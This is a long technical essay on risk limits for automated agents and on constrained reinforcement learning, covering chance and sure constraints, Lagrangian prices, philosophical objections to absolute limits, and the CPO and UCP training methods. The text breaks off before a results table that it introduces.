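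k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over next actions a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

The formula takes the worst outcome the environment could produce and the best reply the agent could make. It contains no probabilities, so an outcome with probability 0.0003 counts as much as one with probability 0.5. The designer has to know which outcomes are possible, and a finite record without a disaster can't show that a disaster is impossible.

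Tracking losses can greatly increase expected profit. Suppose the request-handling agent has a sure budget of $50,000 a day, enough for exactly one loss. If it fixes the number of requests in advance, it can accept only one, for an expected profit of $5, because two requests could both go wrong. If it tracks its losses, it can accept requests until the first loss and then stop, which allows about 864 requests a day on average and an expected profit of about $4,300. With a budget one dollar smaller, it can accept none. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are a general feature of sure constraints, so a small error in the estimated cost can greatly change the best policy.

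The agent can track its budget only if it learns the cost of each action before the next decision. An agent that pays invoices may not find out for weeks that it has paid a fraudster. To be sure of losing no more than €5,000, it would have to count each payment in full against the budget and stop once it had paid €5,000 in total, even if every payment was correct.

The chance constraint also has a flaw when the agent can remember what has happened earlier in the day. Suppose the agent accepts 33 requests a day under the 1% limit and one of them goes wrong. The day already counts as a failure, so the agent can accept all the remaining requests without affecting the constraint. This raises its expected profit from about $165 to $212 a day without changing the chance of a failed day. A policy that exactly maximises profit under this constraint will therefore take the most risk just after a request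 has gone wrong. A tail constraint discourages this because later losses add to the cost of the worst days.

Some methods don't keep a running total of cost. Milosevic and colleagues give each violation a chance of ending the period in which the agent earns reward, so violations reduce the future reward it can expect. They prove that this corresponds to a limit on the probability of "surviving" for a random length of time. In general, such a limit doesn't bound the total cost. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, the average cost can grow without bound while the survival probability stays the same.

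### How hard the best policy is to find

If the model of the task is known and has finitely many states, linear programming can efficiently find the best policy for a budget on average cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete when the budget must hold with certainty, even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

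The reason is that a sure budget can encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two budgets, such as one for money and one for downtime, it is NP-hard to find any policy that satisfies both, and also NP-hard to find a nearly optimal one. The first problem is easy if the agent can always abstain at no cost, because abstaining throughout satisfies both budgets.

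These are worst-case results, and many practical cases are easier. If costs come in whole dollars and the budget is $5,000, the agent only has to distinguish 5,001 levels of remaining budget. McMahan and Zhu show more generally that the problem becomes tractable if costs need few digits. If they need many digits, an algorithm can round them and find a policy efficiently, as long as the largest cost isn't too big and the operator accepts a small overshoot of the budget.

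Limits on averages can also make the problem computationally hard. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers limits on parts of a process and proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy may depend only on the current state. A designer who wants a separate limit for each stage of a task may therefore lose the computational advantage of using averages.

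### Limits and prices

For a CMDP, a limit is closely related to a price. If R is the total reward and λ the price per unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier, the priced objective is

E[R] − λ × E[C]

If some policy keeps average cost strictly below the limit and the agent may randomise between policies, then there is a weight λ for which the best policy within the limit also maximises expected reward minus λ times average cost. The agent is still maximising an expected utility, with λ chosen so that the limit holds.

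In the request example, with profit as the reward, $5 of expected profit balances $15 of expected loss at λ = 1/3. Profit already includes the loss once, so each dollar lost has a total weight of 4/3, and a $50,000 loss counts as about $66,700. The agent accepts all 1,000 requests if λ is below 1/3 and none if it is above. At exactly 1/3, stopping at 333 requests is optimal, but so is accepting any other number. If the requests differed in risk, the agent could use λ to separate those worth accepting from the rest.

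The equivalence holds for one environment at a time, because the matching price, like the $2 million loss, changes with the number and danger of the requests. So there can still be a good reason to specify the limit rather than the price, even though every average-cost limit has a matching price. No finite price can replace a sure constraint in general, because any finite price leaves the break-even probability above zero.

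### Harmful and useful treatments

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out the link between limits and prices for a single decision, whether to treat a patient. A treatment is useful if the patient survives only with it and harmful if the patient survives only without it. Otherwise it makes no difference to survival. If α is the false-positive limit and b the treatment budget, meaning the largest share of patients the policy may treat, the problem is to

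minimise P(the policy withholds a useful treatment)

subject to P(the policy gives a harmful treatment) ≤ α and P(the policy treats) ≤ b

The first condition is a limit on the false-action rate. The two conditions lead to two prices, one for harm and one for using up a treatment. The policy treats a patient with characteristics x when

P(useful | x) ≥ λ₁ × P(harmful | x) + λ₂

An expected-utility maximiser follows the same rule if a useful treatment adds u_g to utility, a harmful one subtracts u_l and every treatment subtracts a further c, where λ₁ = u_l/u_g and λ₂ = c/u_g. For example, with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0.05, a 30% chance of being useful justifies treatment if the chance of harm is 5%, but not if it is 8%. The doctor can choose α and b, which then determine λ₁ and λ₂, or choose λ₁ and λ₂ directly and accept the resulting rates of harm.

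Neither approach shows how often the treatment harms patients. If a treated patient dies, nobody can observe whether they would have lived untreated. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 70% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it. The treatment may help 10% of patients and harm none, or it may help 30% and harm 20%. Both cases produce the same survival rates, so even a very large trial can't show that treating everyone satisfies a 5% limit on harm.

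Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by planning for the worst case that the data allow. They applied this approach to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. Treating almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, while treating almost nobody could deny a useful procedure to as many as 25%. A policy that weighed benefit and harm equally could harm up to 6% and deny a useful procedure to just over 18%. These figures are upper bounds, so the true rates may be much lower.

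Many false actions by software agents are easier to identify, since an operator can usually find out whether anyone wanted a database deleted. An action that is false only because of its consequences is still hard to identify. If a firm loses a customer after its agent sends a blunt email, the firm may never know whether a gentler email would have kept the customer.

### A limit for each chosen action

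Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are referrals to an employee and 50 are payments. All the referrals are right and ten of the payments are wrong. The agent meets a 1% limit averaged over all its decisions, although 20% of its payments are wrong.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, study a stronger limit that rules this out. For each case x, the policy chooses an action and states a minimum utility ν(x) that it expects the action to achieve. A marginal limit, which averages over all decisions, requires

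P(utility ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − α

An action-conditional limit requires the same for every action a that the policy chooses:

P(utility ≥ ν(x) | the policy chooses a) ≥ 1 − α

Under the second condition, safe referrals can't offset risky payments. If "wrong" means falling short of the stated minimum, this condition acts like a separate cap on selective risk for each kind of action. It also requires a separate penalty weight for each action instead of a single one. This makes the optimisation harder, because changing one action's weight changes which cases receive that action, and therefore which cases its limit has to cover.

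Zhu and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays, with four possible actions and α set to 5%. Of the methods compared, only theirs met the limit for every action. Its guaranteed utility was slightly below that of an earlier method with a marginal limit, but it made far fewer critical errors, meaning choices with highly adverse outcomes. It chose to quarantine the patient in 2.72% of cases, while the earlier method never did. A stricter limit therefore doesn't necessarily make a policy avoid unusual actions.

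The protection depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If "delete" is a single action, thousands of correctly deleted temporary files can hide a high error rate on databases, just as the referrals hid the wrong payments. Separate limits for temporary files and databases would prevent this, but each limit needs enough labelled cases of its own, and live databases should rarely be deleted. An action-conditional limit also doesn't cap the total number of errors. An agent that makes 10,000 payments with a 1% error rate gets about 100 of them wrong, so an operator who cares about the total needs to limit that as well.

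## Objections to hard limits, and the replies

Economists and philosophers criticised limits on probability long before anyone trained agents to obey them. Most of their objections concern the chance constraint, and how serious they are depends on whether the limit applies to each action or to a whole task.

### The jump at the limit

Suppose an agent can take an action that gains $10,000 if it is right and loses $50,000 if it is wrong, and the operator has set a 1% limit on the chance of error. At a 0.99% chance of error, the action is worth $9,406 on average and the agent takes it. At 1.01%, the action is worth $9,394 on average and the agent refuses, as it would even if the gain were $10 million.

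This breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility. The axiom concerns any three outcomes where A is better than B and B is better than C. In the version that Stefánsson discusses in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, there must be some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble on the other two:

B ∼ [A with probability p, C with probability 1 − p]

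Here A is the right action, C is the wrong one, and B is referring the matter to an employee. The agent prefers a gamble between A and C to B as long as the chance of error is at most 1%, and prefers B above that. It is never indifferent between the gamble and B, which violates continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out a theorem that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function only if they satisfy continuity and three other axioms, so no such function reproduces this agent's choices. An agent with the same limit avoids this problem if its break-even probability is below 1%, because it then switches to B at a point where it is indifferent.

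Some philosophers reject the axiom anyway. It implies that people should accept some small chance of death in return for a marginal improvement to an already good life, and many feel that they wouldn't. The usual answer is that people already take such risks, for example when they cross a road to pick up a £5 note. Stefánsson replies that taking these risks doesn't make it irrational to refuse them.

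He also shows that it is hard to give up continuity for catastrophes alone. Suppose a planner accepts continuity between neighbouring outcomes in a ranking from worst to best, and agrees that a smaller chance of a bad outcome can always make up for that outcome being slightly worse. Repeating these small trades eventually leads the planner to risk the worst outcome for the smallest possible improvement. To avoid this, the planner has to set a threshold in the ranking, perhaps a fuzzy one, below which such trades are no longer allowed.

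That line separates catastrophic outcomes from tolerable ones, so it supports the sure constraint better than the chance constraint. It gives no reason to treat a 0.99% chance of catastrophe differently from a 1.01% chance.

A more practical reply is that the jump mostly disappears if the limit applies to the policy and the policy may randomise. The agent can then accept the 1.01% action with probability 99%, which keeps the overall chance of error just under 1% and costs the operator about $94 on average. The loss is larger when the risk is well above the limit. At a 2% chance of error, the agent could accept only half the time, and if the gain were $10 million, the operator would forgo about $4.9 million on average. A sensible operator would want to decide that case personally, so the objection is strongest when no one is available to ask.

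### Splitting a risk

A 1% limit on the risk of harm from each action permits two actions with a 0.6% risk each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action does harm is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%. The same limit would forbid a single action with that much risk.

Philosophers know this problem from the debate about absolute moral rules. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier endangers several people's lives, perhaps intentionally. If killing the skier is absolutely wrong unless the threat is intentional, the rule has to specify how sure a rescuer must be of the intent before shooting.

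Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of applying an absolute rule to risky actions is bad. If the rule forbids any action with a non-zero chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. If it sets a probability threshold between the two, it can permit each of two actions but forbid the pair, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. This violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but explodes if both are cut.

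One reply is to treat risky actions like the two wires. An agent that has taken one action with a 0.6% risk may not take the other, so whether the second action is appropriate depends on whether the agent took the first. Huemer answers with the example of criminal trials. If the limit on the risk of punishing anyone innocent were 1%, and courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was below 0.001%, a million convictions close to that standard would still include about ten innocent people on average. The limit would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. If each jury counted only its own past risks, one jury might convict at 95% certainty while another needed 99% because its members had already convicted someone who might have been innocent.

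Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save far more people than it would kill. The last column of the table follows from his numbers.

| Tactic | Chance of killing any innocent person | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
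| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 100% | 10% | 1,000,000 |

A 10% limit on the risk to each person rules out only the shooting, which is plainly the least bad of the three actions. A cap on the expected number of innocent deaths would rank them correctly, so a per-person limit needs to be combined with such a cap.

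Huemer's own solution is to give the rule a large but finite weight W and count a probability p of breaking it as p × W. Two risks then add up, so splitting them changes nothing. The drawback, as always with expected utility, is that a large enough gain justifies any number of violations. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends absolute priorities, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky choices. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves possibility and impossibility results for different kinds of theory with moral constraints.

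Even if absolute priorities fail as a theory of morality, an operator who sets a hard limit has less to justify than a moral philosopher. The operator isn't claiming that one wrong payment is worse than any amount of lost business, and can accept a 1% chance of harm per day while knowing that a year will probably include a bad day. It also matters little if the agent refers an invoice to an employee in the afternoon that it would have paid in the morning, when more of the day's risk budget was left. A defendant could fairly complain about such inconsistency, but a supplier can't if the employee pays the invoice instead.

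A limit per action doesn't control total risk, because an agent can split a risky plan into actions that each fall under the limit. The limit has to cover a defined scope, such as a day, and every action in that scope has to count against the same risk budget. All copies of the agent run by the same operator also have to share that budget. If ten copies each have their own 1% limit and use it in full, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%, assuming failures are independent.

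### When a free test makes things worse

Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. A right action gains $20 and a wrong one loses $500. Under a limit of 1% per action, the agent accepts all of them, for an expected profit of $1,480. A free test then sorts the requests into 50 that never go wrong and 50 that go wrong 2% of the time. The limit forbids the risky half, so the agent accepts only the other 50 and earns $1,000. The test prevents one expected error, but the operator's figures already count that error as a $500 loss, so the test still lowers expected profit by $480.

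Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of chance-constrained planning in which partial information had a negative value and perfect information was even worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a warehouse must meet each day's demand with 99% probability. Meeting demand costs $1,000 on an ordinary day and $1 million on the busiest 1% of days. Without a forecast, the warehouse can prepare for an ordinary day every time and spend $1,000. With a perfect forecast, and the limit applied to each day given that forecast, it must spend $1 million whenever it knows a busy day is coming, so its average daily cost rises to about $11,000.

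The argument went on for more than a decade in *Management Science*. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) compared chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting a shortfall afterwards, and called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied that the critics' example was in error. *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1984) answered that they had dealt with a side issue. Another attempt to remove the anomaly added a utility function, but *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) pointed out that this produces a different problem, so Blau's example still stood.

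An operator can keep the limit and avoid the loss by applying it to all cases together, before the test results are known. If at most 1% of the 100 requests may go wrong on average, the agent can still accept all of them after the test, because 50 requests with no risk and 50 with a 2% risk give one expected error. A policy chosen in advance can ignore the test, so the test can't reduce its value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves a similar result for perfect information under a worst-case rule that ranks whole policies.

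The test becomes useful with a tighter limit. If at most 0.5% of requests may go wrong, the agent can accept 50 requests without the test, for an expected profit of $740. With the test, it can accept the 50 safe requests and 25 of the risky ones, which raises the expected profit to $1,240.

This solution requires the operator to stick to the plan. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traces the problem to another axiom, independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, shouldn't reverse the preference between them. The limit per action violates independence because the agent refuses a 2% request on its own but accepts one when it can't distinguish it from an equal number of safe requests. Wakker shows that anyone who violates independence will sometimes decline free information if they can't commit to their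 later choice in advance. A program can stick to a plan more easily than a person can, but a supervisor who sees "2%" beside a request may well stop it, and then the loss returns.

The operator may also have a good reason to stop it. If the risky half always comes from the same customers, a limit over all requests lets the safe customers' low risk offset theirs. Separate limits for each kind of action prevent that, but they bring back a version of Blau's problem, because dividing the actions more finely can turn a permitted group into a forbidden one. An operator has to decide which cases may share a limit before deciding how strict that limit should be.

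### The size of the breach

A chance constraint treats a loss just over the budget the same as a ruinous one. Suppose a maintenance agent has a 4% chance of corrupting some records, which costs $10,000, and a 1% chance of deleting the database, which costs $100,000. The two never happen together. The operator can afford either a check that prevents the corruption or a backup that halves the cost of a deletion, but not both.

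| Safeguard | Chance of a loss above $5,000 | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on records | 1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Backup | 5% | $900 | $50,000 |

A 1% limit on the probability of losing more than $5,000 forces the operator to choose the check, even though the backup has a lower average loss and halves the largest possible loss.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found the same effect in a model of investors. Value-at-risk is the loss that an investor exceeds only with a given probability α, so capping it is a chance constraint that requires final wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α. The investor maximises expected utility within that limit and can buy protection against any state of the market.

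When the constraint binds, the best plan divides market outcomes into three regions. In good markets, the investor behaves much like one without a limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to end at the floor. The worst markets, whose total probability is exactly α, are the most expensive to insure against, so the investor leaves them uninsured. Paying for protection in the middle region reduces wealth in the other two, so the constrained investor ends up poorer in the worst markets than one without a limit. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected extreme losses are at least as large with the constraint as without it.

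The constraint can also encourage gambling. As the market approaches the uninsured region, the investor may hold more stock than an unconstrained investor would, in the hope of getting back to the floor. The size of these effects depends on the model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that adding sudden price jumps to the model moves the investor towards full insurance and reduces the problem.

Basak and Shapiro address this by limiting the expected shortfall below the floor, weighted by the cost of insuring against it. The investor then buys some protection even against the worst markets and ends up richer in them than an unconstrained investor. A tail constraint also accounts for the size of losses. In the maintenance example, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is $100,000 with the check and $50,000 with the backup, so the operator would choose the backup. The objection is decisive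 against using a chance constraint alone when losses vary widely, but it doesn't count against limits in general.

### What a limit offers in return

Setting a limit for the whole task in advance deals with splitting and harmful information, and limiting the size of losses deals with the investors' problem. Neither restores continuity, because no gain, however large, permits the agent to exceed a limit on the total. Whether an operator should accept that depends on what the limit provides.

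Some losses are hard to price. A hospital may be unable to put a figure on a patient's death but still be able to agree on a maximum rate of avoidable deaths. For a limit on average cost, that rate implies a price in any given setting, so the hospital still faces the trade-off but can set the quantity it finds easier to judge. It can then calculate the implied price as a check, and change the limit if the price is absurd.

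Limits also reduce the damage from estimates that the principal has reason to distrust. The agent described earlier receives 1,000 requests a day, gains $20 from each right action and loses $50,000 from each wrong one. If the operator believes that the probability p of a wrong action is 0.0003 when it is really 0.0006, an agent that maximises expected utility accepts every request. It loses about $10,000 a day on average and has a 45% daily chance of at least one large loss. An agent limited to a 1% daily chance of such a loss accepts 33 requests. Its real chance is about 2%, twice the limit, and it loses about $330 a day on average.

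The operator could also apply a worst-case rule to the two estimates. At the worse estimate, 0.0006, each request loses about $10 on average, so the agent would accept none. Iskandar suggests such a rule for a payer or regulator who wants protection against unsupported optimism, but warns that it can be too conservative when the range of estimates is wide.

The case for limits is strongest when other people bear the harm. If the operator keeps the $20 and a customer loses the $50,000, a positive sum doesn't show that the customer should accept the risk. A limit gives customers some protection that the operator can't trade away for larger gains. But as Huemer's soldier shows, the limit has to cover both the risk to each person and the total harm. Otherwise the agent can satisfy it while causing a great deal of harm, by imposing a small risk on each of many people.

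Finally, limits are easier to audit. An auditor can count wrong payments in a sample without knowing how the firm values right and wrong ones. Basak and Shapiro say value-at-risk is widely used partly because it is easy to interpret, and note that since 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has accepted it as one way for large companies to report market risk. But an agent that optimises under an audited limit will take as much risk as the limit allows. In their model, an investor for whom the limit binds breaches the floor with probability exactly α, the most the limit allows, so an auditor who checked only that probability would find nothing wrong.

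## Training a policy under a constraint

A designer who knows all the probabilities in a small task can use linear programming to find the best policy that keeps the average cost within a limit. A neural-network policy has thousands to billions of weights, and usually nobody has an exact model of its environment, so the designer has to find a good policy by trial and error. Most methods for doing this turn the limit back into a penalty, and much of the difficulty is in choosing the size of the penalty.

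### Fixed penalties

The simplest approach is to choose the penalty before training and leave it alone. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for medical treatment. They count a treatment as harmful if the patient would have done better on a reference treatment, and train a policy to maximise

outcome − β × estimated probability of harm

where the designer sets β in advance. They illustrate the trade-off with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of all cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Giving surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

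By these numbers, surgery both times stops being the best policy when β passes 0.5. If a hospital wanted a harm rate of at most 40%, any β below 0.5 would break the limit, and any β above it would keep harm well below the limit. A designer who hadn't already compared the policies wouldn't know where the change happens. The estimated harm also depends on how closely a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, which can't be determined from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

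*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalised for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it earned high rewards but violated the safety constraint heavily. With a weight of 5, it stayed within the safe area but never learned to earn any reward.

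Sometimes no weight works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. An agent that picks between its two options at random spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is the best possible result.

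Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with rewards of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in a region. If w is below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity, so it spends only half its time in the two regions combined, instead of the required two thirds. If w is above 1, the best policy enters one region and never leaves. If w is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose a policy that meets the requirements. Giving the regions different weights doesn't help, because the agent then avoids the region with the lower weight.

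### The Lagrangian method

The usual remedy is to adjust the weight during training. The designer starts with a Lagrange multiplier λ of zero, or some small value, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes.
2. Measure the average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above the budget B, or lower it if the cost is below B.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

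The rule for the third step is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − B))

where η controls how quickly λ changes. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for doing harm.

The request-handling agent, for example, has an average budget of $5,000 a day, and accepting all 1,000 requests has an expected loss of $15,000. As calculated earlier, its best policy is to accept every request if λ is below 1/3 and none if λ is above 1/3. Suppose that η is 0.00001, that the agent finds the best policy for each λ, and that the designer measures average costs exactly.

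| Round | λ | Requests accepted | Average daily cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | $0 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0 | $0 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 0.40 |

From round 4 onwards, the agent repeats a three-round cycle. It accepts every request in one round of each cycle, so its average cost over time is exactly $5,000. But it never settles on accepting 333 requests. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the agent will either spend three times its budget or do nothing. It also breaks the limit in each of the first four rounds, which matters if it is training on real requests.

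A smaller η would make λ swing less, but the policy would still flip each time λ crossed 1/3. The flips are this extreme because all the requests are identical and the agent adopts the best policy for each λ. With more varied requests and gradual policy updates, the swings would probably be milder.

Another cause of oscillation is that λ reacts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so by the time the cost has come down, λ may be far too high. Achiam and colleagues also saw λ end up too low. Their four-legged robot roughly satisfied its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose too fast for λ to keep up. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, mention a later refinement, PID Lagrangian, that uses control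 theory to make λ oscillate less.

Rare failures make the measurement in the second step unreliable. Suppose the limit on the episode failure probability is 1%, the policy really fails in 2% of episodes, and the designer runs 100 episodes per round. The designer then has a 40% chance of seeing at most one failure, in which case λ stays the same or falls when it should rise. Such errors average out if the designer can run enough episodes for many rounds.

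### Zero duality gap

The theoretical case for adjusting λ rests on a comparison between two problems. For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value that any policy can achieve for

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − B)

A policy within budget has an average cost of at most B, so the term after the minus sign can't reduce its score. Therefore d(λ) is at least the best reward within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes d(λ) as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest value and the best reward within the budget.

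For the request-handling agent, accepting everything scores 5,000 − 10,000λ and accepting nothing scores 5,000λ. The larger of these scores is smallest at λ = 1/3, where both are about $1,667. The best policy within the budget accepts 333⅓ requests on average and also earns about $1,667, so the gap between that minimum and the best reward within the budget is zero. If the agent had to accept all requests every day or refuse them all every day, the best reward within the budget would be zero and the gap would be about $1,667.

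*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy stays strictly within every limit, and the agent can use any randomised policy. The main step is to show that, for any two policies and any choice of weights, there is a third policy that visits each state and takes each action there with the weighted average of their frequencies. The agent can therefore achieve any weighted average of the two policies' rewards and costs.

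When the gap is zero, solving the dual problem gives the best achievable reward. But a policy that is best for the right λ can still break the limit, as accepting all 1,000 requests does at λ = 1/3.

Real agents also don't fully meet the conditions. A neural network can't represent every policy, and Paternain and colleagues prove that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the error. They acknowledge that common policy networks often can't approximate every distribution over actions, because these networks output only an average action and sometimes its variance. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for each λ, which is hard to check for a large network.

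They tested the method on an agent that had to cross one of two bridges on a grid. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the limit required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge. The gap fell almost to zero when an exact algorithm found the best route for each λ, but it shrank more slowly when the policy took a single learning step per round. Making the policy treat neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

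The result also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only within a range and wants a policy that works in the worst case. In this example, the duality gap is positive unless the range is a single value.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the oscillation. They train a policy that takes λ as an extra input, and they keep updating λ while the trained agent runs. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then satisfy every requirement with probability one, and that its reward is close to the best possible, especially if η is small. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies the requirements, and that measurements are unbiased.

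The request-handling agent would accept every request on about one day in three for as long as it operated. The operator would meet the average budget but couldn't promise a customer anything about next week.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

With the Lagrangian method, policies can break the limit during training even if the final one satisfies it. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. CPO was the first general-purpose method for neural-network policies to guarantee this.

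At each update, CPO uses episodes from the current policy to estimate how changes to the network would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within B. Unlike the Lagrangian method, it recalculates the weight on cost from scratch each time, so it doesn't carry over a λ that has become too high or too low.

These estimates come from the states the old policy visited, and a very different policy might visit others. CPO therefore keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one. It measures the difference between their action probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical, and requires the average divergence to be at most κ.

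Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost after an update is at most

B + √(2κ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is an "advantage" term: the largest difference, over all states, between two expected future costs. The first is the cost if the new policy chooses the next action and the old policy chooses all later ones, and the second is the cost if the old policy chooses every action.

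With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

If the cost of each step is at most 1, however, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 under any policy. The guarantee therefore permits more harm than the agent could do. The designer would need a κ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller, to reduce the permitted excess to 1 with the same ε. The bound is tighter for short horizons. With γ = 0.9 and the original κ, it permits an excess of about 1.3, out of a possible total of 10.

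Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would satisfy the limit every time, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use. CPO takes larger steps and relies on approximations that the proof doesn't cover. If the policy ends up so far over the limit that no allowed update can bring it back, CPO makes an update that only reduces cost, without regard to reward. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

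In the CPO paper's tests on simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. These results are better evidence for CPO than the bound is, though they come from a small set of simulated tasks.

CPO is still a starting point for new methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). One weakness that later work has tried to fix is that CPO limits only the average cost. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead look at the highest cost of any single step in an episode. They require the mean of this cost plus k times its variance to stay below a threshold. If it does, the highest cost stays below the threshold with probability at least

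1 − 1/(k²v + 1)

where v is the smallest variance that any policy produces. With v = 1, a probability of 99% requires k to be about 10. Even the policy with the smallest variance must then keep its mean about ten units below the threshold, whereas 2.3 units would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution. The formula is cautious because it holds for every distribution, but the designer also needs to know v, which is hard to establish for a learned agent.

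### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also try to control the expensive episodes, by changing the quantity whose average the designer limits. Their utility-constrained policies (UCP) have to satisfy

E[max(C − B, 0)] ≤ 0

The expression max(C − B, 0) is the overshoot, the amount by which an episode exceeds its budget. It is zero for every episode within the budget, so episodes under the budget can't offset those over it. Requiring the average overshoot to be zero is a sure constraint, because the average is zero only if the probability of exceeding the budget is zero, but training only approximates this requirement.

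The method is a modified Lagrangian method. The agent tracks its remaining budget, and one of its networks predicts the whole distribution of future costs, because the algorithm needs that distribution to estimate the overshoot. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and each budget level has its own λ. The operator can therefore choose or change the budget after training without having to train a new policy.

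Since the overshoot is never negative, λ could only rise under the ordinary rule. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore let λ fall when the average overshoot is below one millionth. In one navigation task with a budget of zero, the agent's average return (its total reward per episode) was 26.2 with this tolerance and 13.3 without it.

They tested UCP on Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks for simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves towards goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles, and incurs costs for actions such as entering hazardous areas. In the velocity tasks, it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. The table compares UCP with an otherwise identical agent that limits average cost, both with a cost budget of 25. Each row covers five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

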